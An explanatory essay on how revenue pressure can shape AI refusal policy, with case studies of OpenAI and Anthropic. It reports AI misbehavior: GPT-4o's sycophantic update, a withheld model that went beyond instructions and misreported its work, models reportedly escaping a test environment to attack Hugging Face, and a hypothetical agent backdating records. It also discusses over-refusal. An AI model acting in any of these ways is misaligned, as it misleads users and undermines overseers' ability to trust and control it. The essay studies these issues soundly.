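# Separating AI developers' behavior-policy teams from sales and revenue functions

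## Who decides what an AI model refuses, and how can revenue reach that decision?

A refusal policy is the set of rules on which requests an AI model declines, answers in part, or answers in full. Companies that train large models, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), write these rules themselves. They also earn their money from the people and businesses whose requests the rules govern, and some of those customers want fewer refusals. Banks that publish research on companies they do business with, agencies that rate the bonds of firms that pay them, and drug companies that answer doctors' scientific questions have faced similar problems, and all have tried to separate the staff who make the judgment from the staff who bring in the money. An AI developer could try the same with its behavior-policy team, the staff who write refusal policy and judge whether a model follows it.

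A developer cannot simply ignore customers' complaints about refusals, because the complaints may be right. A model over-refuses when it declines a request that the policy, correctly applied, would allow. OpenAI (2025) gives an example in its Model Spec, the public rulebook for its models, in which a shop owner asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A model that replies "I can't help with that" has broken the rules.

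Suppose a large business customer uses an accounting agent, a program that runs on a developer's model and files receipts and posts entries to the books with little supervision. The agent keeps refusing to backdate expense records, and the customer asks the developer to make it stop refusing. Part of the request may be legitimate, because a clerk who enters a March receipt in April should record the March date. But if the customer wants the agent to change the date on which a manager approved an expense, so that an auditor or tax office believes the approval came earlier than it did, the customer is asking for a falsified record. Who at the developer has the authority to grant the request?

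### Four places where someone could say yes

What a model refuses depends first on written rules, which usually take two forms. A model specification describes how the model should behave, and a usage policy tells customers what they may do with it. OpenAI's Model Spec gives every instruction one of five levels of authority, which determine who can change it. Root rules hold in every conversation, and neither a customer nor a hidden message from OpenAI can lift them. Only OpenAI can vary system rules, for instance by product or by the user's age. The next two levels are instructions from businesses that build on the model, then those from end users. The lowest level consists of guidelines, which context alone can override. For example, a request to talk like a pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing.

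Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec around five values in October 2026 and that most rules remain defaults that customers can change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the hierarchy essentially unchanged, though the explanation of what root rules are for now puts more weight on breaking the law.

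Backdating is close to that top level. The 2025 text covers a similar case, in which a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model should decline and offer help with an appeal instead. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* more directly bans the creation of falsified "financial or employment records", so the customer in the example would want help with something it had already agreed not to do.

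According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change to the Spec, dozens of people have written text for it, and a broad group from across the company approves the final version. OpenAI lists research, engineering, product, safety, policy, legal, communications and global affairs among those who contribute. The list doesn't name sales, though it ends with "other functions". Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is published under its writers' names and sets out the values that the company trains into its model. To permit backdating in either document, somebody would have to redraft a rule so that altering dates counts as ordinary bookkeeping, and then publish it. A less visible route for such a change is through more detailed rules. Anthropic provides for supplementary guidelines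 on matters such as medical advice and cybersecurity, and OpenAI acknowledges that the public Spec may not include every detail.

A model first learns from a large amount of text. Post-training then turns the rules into behavior by shaping the model's manner, helpfulness and refusals. Research engineers do most of this work. They assemble example conversations, write the instructions for grading answers, and decide how much weight to give each kind of example. Fortune (2026) describes Anthropic's method, in which the model criticizes and revises its own responses against the written principles.

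A model may not follow its written rules even when everyone acts in good faith. OpenAI aims to keep its Spec up to about three months ahead of its models. It says models fall short of the Spec because training lags behind new text, can accidentally teach the wrong thing, and cannot cover every situation, and because models can apply what they learn to new situations in unintended ways. In the example, a manager might tell an engineer to cut refusals in accounting tasks, and the engineer might add a few hundred training conversations in which the agent edits dates as told. No document would change, the engineer might never have thought about fraud, and to outsiders the result would look like any other gap between the Spec and the model. OpenAI publishes test scenarios that could catch some such gaps, but they include only a few examples for each rule.

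The next stage is the launch gate, where the developer approves a model or update or holds it back. Evaluators bring test results, product managers a schedule, and safety and legal staff their objections, and a senior executive usually makes the final decision. OpenAI's best-known rules for this stage, its Preparedness Framework, cover the risks of frontier capabilities and the safeguards they require. An agent's willingness to falsify a date hardly counts as such a risk, so the decision would rest on ordinary judgment. If the new version backdates records in some share of tests, the executive who reads that result and ships it anyway is the person who allows the behavior.

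The last is the customer exception, a change to a model's default limits for one customer or class of customers. Some exceptions are public and have stated criteria. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for certain government customers, and its help page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* lists what the company weighs: whether the model suits the task, the agency's legal authority, the agency's willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, the safeguards in place, and the degree of independent and democratic oversight. The list does not include the customer's spending. Anthropic has allowed legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis on this basis. Security and life-science customers can also apply for adjusted safeguards through certain programs.

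The accounting customer would not go through a program like that. Its account manager would more likely ask a product manager or a support engineer to change the hidden instructions for that one account, or to switch off a filter. Two or three people could agree to this in an afternoon, and nobody outside the company would see any trace. Changing the written specification takes agreement from the most people and leaves the most public record, so someone who wanted a quiet exception would seek a change to the instructions or filters instead.

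### What makes it a conflict of interest

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines it as any situation where a secondary interest might unduly influence a professional's judgment about a primary one. For refusal policy, the primary interest is deciding correctly what the model should refuse, both for users and for anyone else an answer might hurt. Revenue is a legitimate secondary interest, objectionable only when it outweighs the primary one.

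A conflict of interest in this sense exists even if no one has given in to it. According to the National Academies, policies address circumstances rather than motives because the work involves many small judgments, reviewers can rarely infer a motive from them, and the people competent to judge a decision may be able to do so only after the damage is done. The same reasons apply to post-training, where a refusal rule is put into practice through thousands of ratings of individual answers. Money can also influence people without their noticing, and the sums need not be large.

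The committee distinguishes a conflict of interest from a conflict of obligation, in which two primary interests collide, as helpfulness and harm prevention routinely do. An engineer who thinks the accounting agent blocks too many honest date corrections is raising a conflict of obligation. A salesperson whose bonus depends on the renewal could make the same argument, but that would also involve a conflict of interest. The salesperson's argument might still be correct, so such cases are hard to police by examining the arguments.

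OpenAI recognizes the problem in the model's own behavior. Its Model Spec forbids the model to pursue revenue for the company. For a case where a user on the free plan wonders about upgrading, the Spec warns of a "potential conflict of interest" and tells the model not to steer people toward paid plans they don't need. OpenAI also describes this section as a commitment to train its models to optimize answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. This leaves open who manages and pays the people who carry out the commitment.

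### How revenue gets in

The most direct way for revenue to influence what a model refuses is through a numerical target. A company that wants less over-refusal needs a number to track, and the refusal rate is the easiest to measure. A script can count refusals, but a person has to read each one and apply the policy to determine whether it was wrongful. A team told to halve refusals in finance will therefore get equal credit for fixing the March receipt and for letting the false approval date through.

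Pay has a more diffuse influence. A bonus tied to sales or renewals gives its holder a reason to care about a particular account, while equity gives nearly everyone in the company, including the behavior-policy team, a stake in total revenue. One accounting customer barely affects the share price, so equity probably matters little in the backdating case and more in deciding how strict the model should be with all business customers.

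Revenue can influence refusals through budgets and reporting lines without any explicit instruction. A reporting line is the chain of managers who direct, assess and can dismiss a member of staff. If the head of the behavior-policy team and the head of sales both report to one executive, a dispute over the accounting customer goes to that executive, who will have to explain the lost contract. The same executive may decide the behavior-policy team's headcount for next year and how much computing power it gets for its tests. A team that has blocked three deals can therefore infer, without being told, that blocking a fourth might reduce its resources.

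Launch dates put pressure on everyone at once. When a company has announced a release, or a salesperson has promised a feature by the end of the quarter, people can state the cost of another week of testing in dollars but can only guess at the harm it might prevent. The burden of proof then tends to shift from the product side, which had to show that the model was ready, to the team, which now has to show that it is unsafe to ship.

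Revenue can also reach the decision through a direct request from a large customer. The request comes with the customer's name and contract value, and it is rarely labeled as a request to permit fraud. It will be filed as a ticket reporting that the agent "fails to update date fields", and an engineer will treat it as a bug.

Revenue can also push a developer toward more refusals. One of OpenAI's three goals for the 2025 Spec was to protect the company from legal and reputational harm, and many corporate buyers fear an embarrassing answer more than an unhelpful one. A business can narrow what the model does inside its own product, as with a recipe app whose assistant won't discuss sports, with little effect on anyone else. But if the developer makes the model refuse more for everybody in order to reassure nervous buyers, the change also affects people who have no part in those contracts,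 such as a nurse or a novelist.

A looser rule does not prove commercial pressure either. Anthropic narrowed a blanket restriction on political content after users complained that it interfered with policy research and civic education, but it kept the ban on deceptive uses and voter targeting. In that case, customers influenced the written policy openly, and anyone could read the reasons for the change.

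### The customer pays and someone else bears the harm

Most product faults hurt the customer, who then complains. A customer whose agent miscalculates invoices will say so, and a developer that listens ends up with a better product. But when a customer asks for unlawful help, such as backdating records, the customer is pleased if the agent complies. The losses fall on the tax authority, a lender who relied on the accounts, or shareholders, none of whom buys anything from the developer or can know that a model was involved.

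Competition doesn't prevent AI models from being restricted too little. OpenAI gives businesses wide latitude partly because it trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules on their users will lose out in an open market. That is a fair argument about too much restriction, but third parties harmed by too little aren't customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere. A customer whose request is refused may also find a rival developer willing to accept it.

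Legal risk partly offsets the commercial pressure, because a developer that knowingly helps to falsify accounts risks liability and a scandal. But those consequences are uncertain and may come years later, while the contract is lost this quarter. Sales staff can also make a respectable argument. Anthropic's terms make users responsible for what their agents do, so a salesperson can sincerely say that the dates are the customer's responsibility.

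### What separation could mean

Separation can mean at least four arrangements, which a company can adopt singly or together. The behavior-policy team can have different managers, so that nobody responsible for sales can direct, assess or dismiss its members. The company can pay the team differently, with no bonus tied to revenue and perhaps limits on equity. It can set up an information barrier, which is a set of rules on what two parts of one firm may say to each other, sometimes with a lawyer or compliance officer present when they talk. Or it can move the team's work into a different legal entity with its own board.

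These measures block different channels. Separate managers would stop the head of sales from overruling the team on the accounting customer, but everyone would still hold the same shares. Different pay removes a personal reason to say yes but doesn't prevent a budget cut. A contact rule keeps the account manager's ticket from reaching the engineer, but it may also keep out the news that the agent is wrongly refusing honest corrections. A separate entity is the most complete separation on paper, but if the developer is its only funder, the developer can still apply pressure through the budget. None of the four measures prevents pressure from launch dates unless the team also has the power to delay a release.

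## Has commercial pressure changed how AI models behave?

Companies rarely publish their reasons for changing a model's behavior, so most claims that a company made a change for revenue are guesses. Three cases since 2025 are documented well enough to examine. OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. It also announced erotic content for adults, then dropped the plan. Anthropic loosened its limits for US government customers and later refused to remove them entirely.

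### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and GPT-4o was the default model. On Friday, April 25, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to dampen the effect. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

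OpenAI first blamed GPT‑4o's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, then explained the mechanics on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, the developer scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, is safe, follows the Model Spec and pleases users. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check, which means the model could become more flattering without anyone deciding that it should.

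The checks before launch gave mixed results. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, which the Model Spec already discouraged. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new version, reported that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' reactions, and a week later called this the wrong decision. In its account, OpenAI wrote "we decided" without naming anyone.

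*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, provides some of the missing detail. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update. In 2023 OpenAI had hired a company to measure how often people used ChatGPT, which Turley said was controversial among colleagues who didn't see why it mattered. By April 2025 the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important measure. Four employees said the winning version, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day. The testers with doubts were on the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone and had opened a channel on the company's chat system to discuss the flattery. The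 company released HH anyway. The reporters don't name the person who approved it either.

OpenAI concedes that users' approval outweighed its testers' doubts. The evidence that return visits mattered to HH's selection comes mainly from employees whom the reporters don't name, but it fits OpenAI's own description of its A/B tests, which lists "usage patterns" among the things measured. No one has produced a message in which an executive approved HH for the sake of revenue, so that motive has to be inferred. The inference is a small one, since OpenAI needed to keep increasing the number of people who use and pay for ChatGPT, though the company's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, offered a more innocent explanation, that people return to a product because it is useful.

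Later events make the commercial explanation more plausible. Chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged at the time that the version OpenAI restored had also been too flattering, but going back further would have meant losing gains in math, science and coding. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, but some users found it cold. In October Turley told all employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year. The people who judge the model's behavior therefore received a complaint about that behavior together with a growth target.

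The April update made GPT-4o more flattering, but neither OpenAI nor the Times reported that it made the model accept more requests that the rules forbid. The update still matters for refusal policy because the same training shapes both flattery and refusals. Users will often press thumbs-down when they are refused, whether or not the refusal was right, so giving more weight to their ratings should reduce correct refusals as well as mistaken ones. A proposal to loosen refusals would also go through the same launch approval process, in which OpenAI in April gave good usage numbers more weight than the objections of the staff who were supposed to judge behavior.

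Before the rollback, the OpenAI safety tests that could stop a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Afterward, the company promised to also block releases over deception, unreliability, hallucination (inventing facts) or personality problems, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.

OpenAI has since held back at least one model over its behavior. In September 2026 it chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). Tests had found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then describe inaccurately what it had done (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). This is some evidence that the promise affects OpenAI's release decisions. However, paying customers don't want an agent that exceeds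 its instructions and misreports its work, so commercial and safety interests largely favored the same decision. A harder test of the promise would be a fault that users enjoy, as they enjoyed HH.

### The plan for adult content

OpenAI's ban on erotica is an ordinary refusal rule that began before ChatGPT existed. Replika, an app for creating chatbot companions, was an early OpenAI customer, and some of its users became dependent on their companions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe an internal debate in which Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, and others thought it risky to let Replika use the technology, while some colleagues argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its models for adult content.

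In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adult users. When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). The company announced the plan before it had advice from a newly formed council of outside experts, which it said it would ask how erotica might affect users' well-being. The council later opposed the plan unanimously, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, which drew on Financial Times reporting. OpenAI's age-estimation system also misclassified minors as adults in about 12% of cases. With some 100 million underage users a week, that error rate could let in around 12 million of them.

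One internal opponent, Ryan Beiermeister, was vice president of product policy and ran the team that develops rules for how people may use OpenAI's products. She had told colleagues she opposed the launch. OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Futurism. The company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she calls "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure was "not related to any issue she raised while working at ..."

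Public evidence confirms that the employee objected and was dismissed, but it doesn't show that the two were connected. It would therefore be wrong to treat this as a case of a company firing someone for defending a refusal rule. However, OpenAI had no independent body that could tell outsiders or the rest of the policy staff whether its account was right, so an employee deciding whether to oppose the next launch has to guess whether it was.

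OpenAI delayed the feature twice and put it on hold indefinitely in March 2026 after resistance from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The company confirmed the decision to the Financial Times. According to Android Authority, it wants to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on a product. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026) also mentions a technical reason, which was trouble retraining models that had previously avoided such material. In early September there was still no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotica, according to the Brazilian outlet A Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

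A commercial motive is plausible, but it is again an inference. The announcement came in the same month as Turley's growth memo, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries present erotica as one of several options that OpenAI hoped would keep people coming back. But Altman's stated reason, that the company shouldn't police adults' morals, resembles what some employees had argued years earlier about a customer OpenAI then gave up. Investors also helped to stop the plan, so financial interests were not simply opposed to caution. The episode does suggest that the product-policy team had no veto, because its head objected and the plan continued until a wider group, including investors, objected as well.

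### Government customers and the Pentagon dispute

Anthropic was open from the start about loosening refusals for government customers. In June 2025 it announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies. *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) lists among the models' advantages that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Anthropic said it built the models on direct feedback from these customers and put them through the same safety tests as its other models. Of the three cases, this one shows the clearest link between what customers asked for and what a model refuses, and the evidence comes from the developer's own advertisement.

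The usage policy for these customers was looser too. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government, lists many of the details as undisputed facts. By January 2026 the policy for Pentagon work permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon was using Claude. The dispute that followed was therefore about what the customer could do with Claude, and only indirectly about which requests Claude would decline.

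In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic already had an agreement with the department worth up to $200 million over two years. The company agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications, according to an appeals court order that Reason (2026) reprinted. At a meeting on February 24 Hegseth told Anthropic that none of the department's many other vendors had raised such concerns, and gave the company three days to agree.

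Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from sensitive defense contracts. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

The District Court names two people on Anthropic's side of the negotiations with the Pentagon. Chief executive Dario Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with an under secretary, Emil Michael, for three months, and he and Sarah Heck, the head of policy, attended the February meeting. Amodei's arguments relied partly on the company's training and testing, which had led it to believe that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. So the findings of people who study the model's behavior reached the negotiation. But nothing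 in the court's account suggests that those people had the authority to refuse, or that Amodei needed their consent to give up the other restrictions.

A chief executive is also responsible for revenue. Amodei turned down the Pentagon, a large customer, at great expense, which shows that a chief executive can put a limit ahead of a contract. It doesn't show that his successor would do the same, or that he would for a limit that mattered less to the company's identity. Anthropic told the court that dropping the two prohibitions would erode the purpose its founders created it for, and few refusal rules are that important. Anthropic may also have had a commercial reason to refuse, since a reputation for caution could help it win other customers.

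There was nearly a customer exception as well. Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the prohibitions. Michael presented this as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations, but the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policies. Still, if Michael described the offer correctly, someone at Anthropic would have had to decide by telephone whether to lift one of its most important limits for a powerful customer. A behavior-policy team could hardly have examined the question during such a call.

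Courts have disagreed about whether the government's response was retaliation. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, though she noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on September 25 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority found it reasonable to designate the company after its refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation.

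Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it. Meanwhile the Pentagon has been replacing the company's models, and in September it expected to finish moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

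The government could threaten penalties that an ordinary customer could not. It also considered invoking the Defense Production Act, which might have compelled Anthropic to supply its models without restrictions. The dispute is therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic, or any other developer, would respond to a bank that threatened to take its business elsewhere.

### Were the old limits too strict?

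Some of this loosening may have corrected over-refusal. The best example is a small one from 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. When Anthropic learned of this, it worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The District Court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the solution. Loosening the limit after a customer's complaint was probably better for the public as well as for the customer.

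The change for classified documents can be defended in a similar way. Caution about secret documents makes some sense in a public model, because the user may have no right to them. Only people who work in classified environments can use Claude Gov, so much of the reason for that caution disappears. Offensive cyber operations are harder to judge because they might harm people other than the customer, and the case for allowing such work depends on how far one trusts the agency's legal authority and oversight.

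Models that refuse too often can also harm third parties. The appeals court's majority took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. This addresses the fear of deliberate sabotage, but not the more ordinary worry that a model might decline a legitimate request at a bad moment.

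A useful test is whether the developer would have made the same change for a customer who paid nothing. The help for the public health agency would probably pass. Outsiders can't apply the test to the restrictions that Anthropic gave up in its talks with the Pentagon, because the court's summary of those talks doesn't list them. Some may have been too broad all along, while others may have been sensible limits that the company was willing to give up to keep the two it cared about most. OpenAI's adult content plan is also ambiguous, since one can believe both that adults should be able to write erotica with a chatbot and that OpenAI timed the announcement to attract more users.

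### What no outsider can see

Even in these unusually well-documented cases, the most important facts are missing. OpenAI hasn't published how much weight it gave to users' ratings in April 2025, or who overruled the Model Behavior team. Outside researchers can't measure how much less Claude Gov refuses, or on which subjects, because they can't access it. The Claude Gov software records a risk score for each prompt, but even Anthropic can't see the scores.

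The terms that other suppliers accepted are hard to compare with Anthropic's. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published. His remark is weak evidence because he was describing a competitor that had just won the business, and few people outside the two companies and the government could check it.

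These cases also came to light in unusual ways. Users mocked the GPT-4o update within hours, employees talked to reporters about it, and a lawsuit put Anthropic's emails into a court file. A change that pleased every customer, such as an accounting agent altering approval dates more readily, would be much less likely to surface. Outsiders also don't hear about it when a policy team persuades an executive to keep a limit that a customer wanted removed, because the model goes on refusing as before.

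## Where do behavior-policy teams sit inside AI companies today?

Outsiders know more about OpenAI's internal organization than about any other large developer's, because its job postings describe what each team does and journalists cover its reorganizations. In 2026, at least three teams in different parts of OpenAI helped decide what its models refuse. Anthropic has disclosed who wrote its main rulebook and who enforces its policy on catastrophic risks. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta disclose much less about decision-making in their safety policies.

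### Three teams at OpenAI

OpenAI's Model Policy team writes the rules for how models handle dangerous subjects. It belongs to Safety Systems, the department that tests models, builds safeguards and takes part in release decisions. *Model Policy Manager*, a job notice for a specialist in biological and chemical risks, describes the work as deciding how models should handle, for instance, a question about pathogen research, and sorting such questions into categories that engineers use for training data, tests and monitoring. The team also covers mental health and the safety of teenagers. Another notice for the team lists "when should a model help, when should it refuse" among the questions to settle.

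A separate team at OpenAI, Personality & Model Behavior, shapes how ChatGPT treats its users. *Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, an OpenAI job notice online in August 2026, places the team under Post-training. Judging by its name, the team is the successor to the Model Behavior team, which had doubts about GPT-4o that OpenAI overrode in April 2025. The notice describes the ideal candidate as "passionate about product-driven research" and says the team is particularly interested in how individual users want ChatGPT to behave. The team's researchers build the reward signals used in training, so they could change how often a model refuses requests without anyone editing a rule.

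OpenAI's Product Policy team writes and enforces the rules on how customers may use the company's services. According to OpenAI's *Product Policy, Cyber Policy Manager*, the team's cybersecurity specialist works closely with engineers, lawyers and safety staff, and with the "go-to-market teams" that sell the product. The specialist also helps turn risks into launch decisions and enforcement guidance.

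The customer who wants an accounting agent to backdate approvals would probably be referred to Product Policy, since falsifying records is a question of permitted use, not of pathogens or ChatGPT's manner. The team most likely to handle an ordinary commercial request is therefore the one whose job notice mentions sales staff. This contact is useful because people who write cybersecurity rules need to know what honest security firms are trying to do, and sales staff hear about it every day. But it also means that OpenAI has no general information barrier between the people who sell its products and the people who write its usage rules.

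All three job notices offer equity on top of salaries ranging from $207,000 to $555,000. None mentions a bonus linked to sales, though job notices may not list every part of the pay. So the staff who set refusal policy at OpenAI have a financial interest in the company's growth, but there is no public evidence that they earn more when a particular customer renews.

### The reorganizations of 2026

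OpenAI has had safety and research under common leadership since at least March 2025, when Altman expanded the role of Mark Chen, the chief research officer, to cover progress in both capability and safety. OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025) says Chen would also "tightly integrate research and product development" to turn research into products more quickly. The Information reported that Altman still oversaw the safety and security teams directly until 2026, when he gave that up to focus on raising capital and building data centers.

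In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems for two years, left the company. Chen told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research leader. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems under Glaese, according to Gizmodo. The Model Policy team's reporting line therefore runs through Jain and Glaese, and presumably to Chen.

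A dispute followed in August over the Preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after some of the company's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson said that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) corrected its earlier story and said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro had left his job as the team's head. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by August 18, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The article also says both sides agree that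 responsibilities are divided by subject.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a team. If three specialists each cover one danger and share a manager, a company can call them a team while a reporter says the team is gone. For refusal policy, it matters more whether the specialists report to the same person as before or to someone new, and OpenAI says they report to Jain.

OpenAI had already closed three other safety teams: Superalignment in May 2024, AGI Readiness that October, and Mission Alignment in early 2026, when it moved the team's seven employees elsewhere, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported. None of these teams was responsible for writing refusal rules, so their closures are weak evidence about refusal policy. Turnover among senior safety staff probably matters more, because a new manager is in a weaker position to delay a launch than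 one who has run the department for years. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the departures of the head of ethics, who left after less than a year, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams and left in July.

OpenAI's revenue leadership changed just as quickly. Fidji Simo, the chief executive of applications, stepped down in July for health reasons, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, took over her responsibilities, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*. In August Brockman told Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, that her time at the company was ending after eight months, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*. Dali Rajic, an executive from the security company Wiz, replaced her. Axios' *OpenAI replaces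 revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026) describes Brockman as consolidating operating responsibility under himself while OpenAI expands its enterprise business and prepares to go public.

*OpenAI*, an organization chart (Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy, 2026), shows Brockman reporting to Altman in March 2026. If he still does, the reporting lines from sales and safety meet at Altman, who has stepped back from managing safety day to day. No published chart shows who has made the final decision on disputed refusals since the summer.

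### Should the policy team sit inside research?

Chen defended the July change by saying that safety work should have an "earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. A team that works alongside the researchers can object while changes are still easy to make, rather than having to ask for a delay just before launch, when the company has already spent the money and promised a date.

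This argument is especially strong for refusals, because training determines whether a model follows the rules. Suppose the policy team writes a rule that an accounting agent must never alter an approval date. If the team sits next to the post-training engineers, its members can read the example conversations before anyone trains on them, and can notice when a rule is so crude that the agent refuses to make honest corrections. Otherwise, they may not learn until the final tests that the new model alters approval dates anyway.

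The Next Web also presents a case for dividing up the work on catastrophic risks. In a central department, people who don't work closely with the models can end up writing warnings that are filed and forgotten. Many security organizations have moved their analysts into engineering teams for that reason.

Critics of the July change reply that a safety team inside research has less independence, and less leverage to delay or block a product, than one that reports directly to top leadership. They are right about leverage, because early access lets a team persuade people, but if persuasion fails, the decision falls to someone who is also responsible for the progress of the research. On the Preparedness work, The Next Web objects that no single team now has a complete view, and that the power to call a halt has moved to people inside the teams that ship the product.

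Both sides are mostly arguing about separating the policy team from research, not from sales. A research chief doesn't usually have a sales quota, so moving the team into research could even distance it from the account managers. But since 2025 Chen's job has included getting research into products faster, and a research department has launch dates to meet. The July change therefore protects the team better against a single customer's request than against deadline pressure.

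OpenAI has still held models back since the reorganizations. In early August it slowed its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold, and in September it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI hasn't said who made the August decision. Neither case shows how the company would respond if customers wanted a looser refusal rule.

### What OpenAI's directors may consider

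OpenAI's directors must not consider money when deciding some questions. This rule dates from October 2025, when OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change on conditions. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, worth some $130 billion, and can appoint the company's directors.

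OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only its mission when deciding "safety and security issues", and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has scrutinized OpenAI's restructuring, considers this rule for directors the most important of the 20 concessions that California and Delaware obtained.

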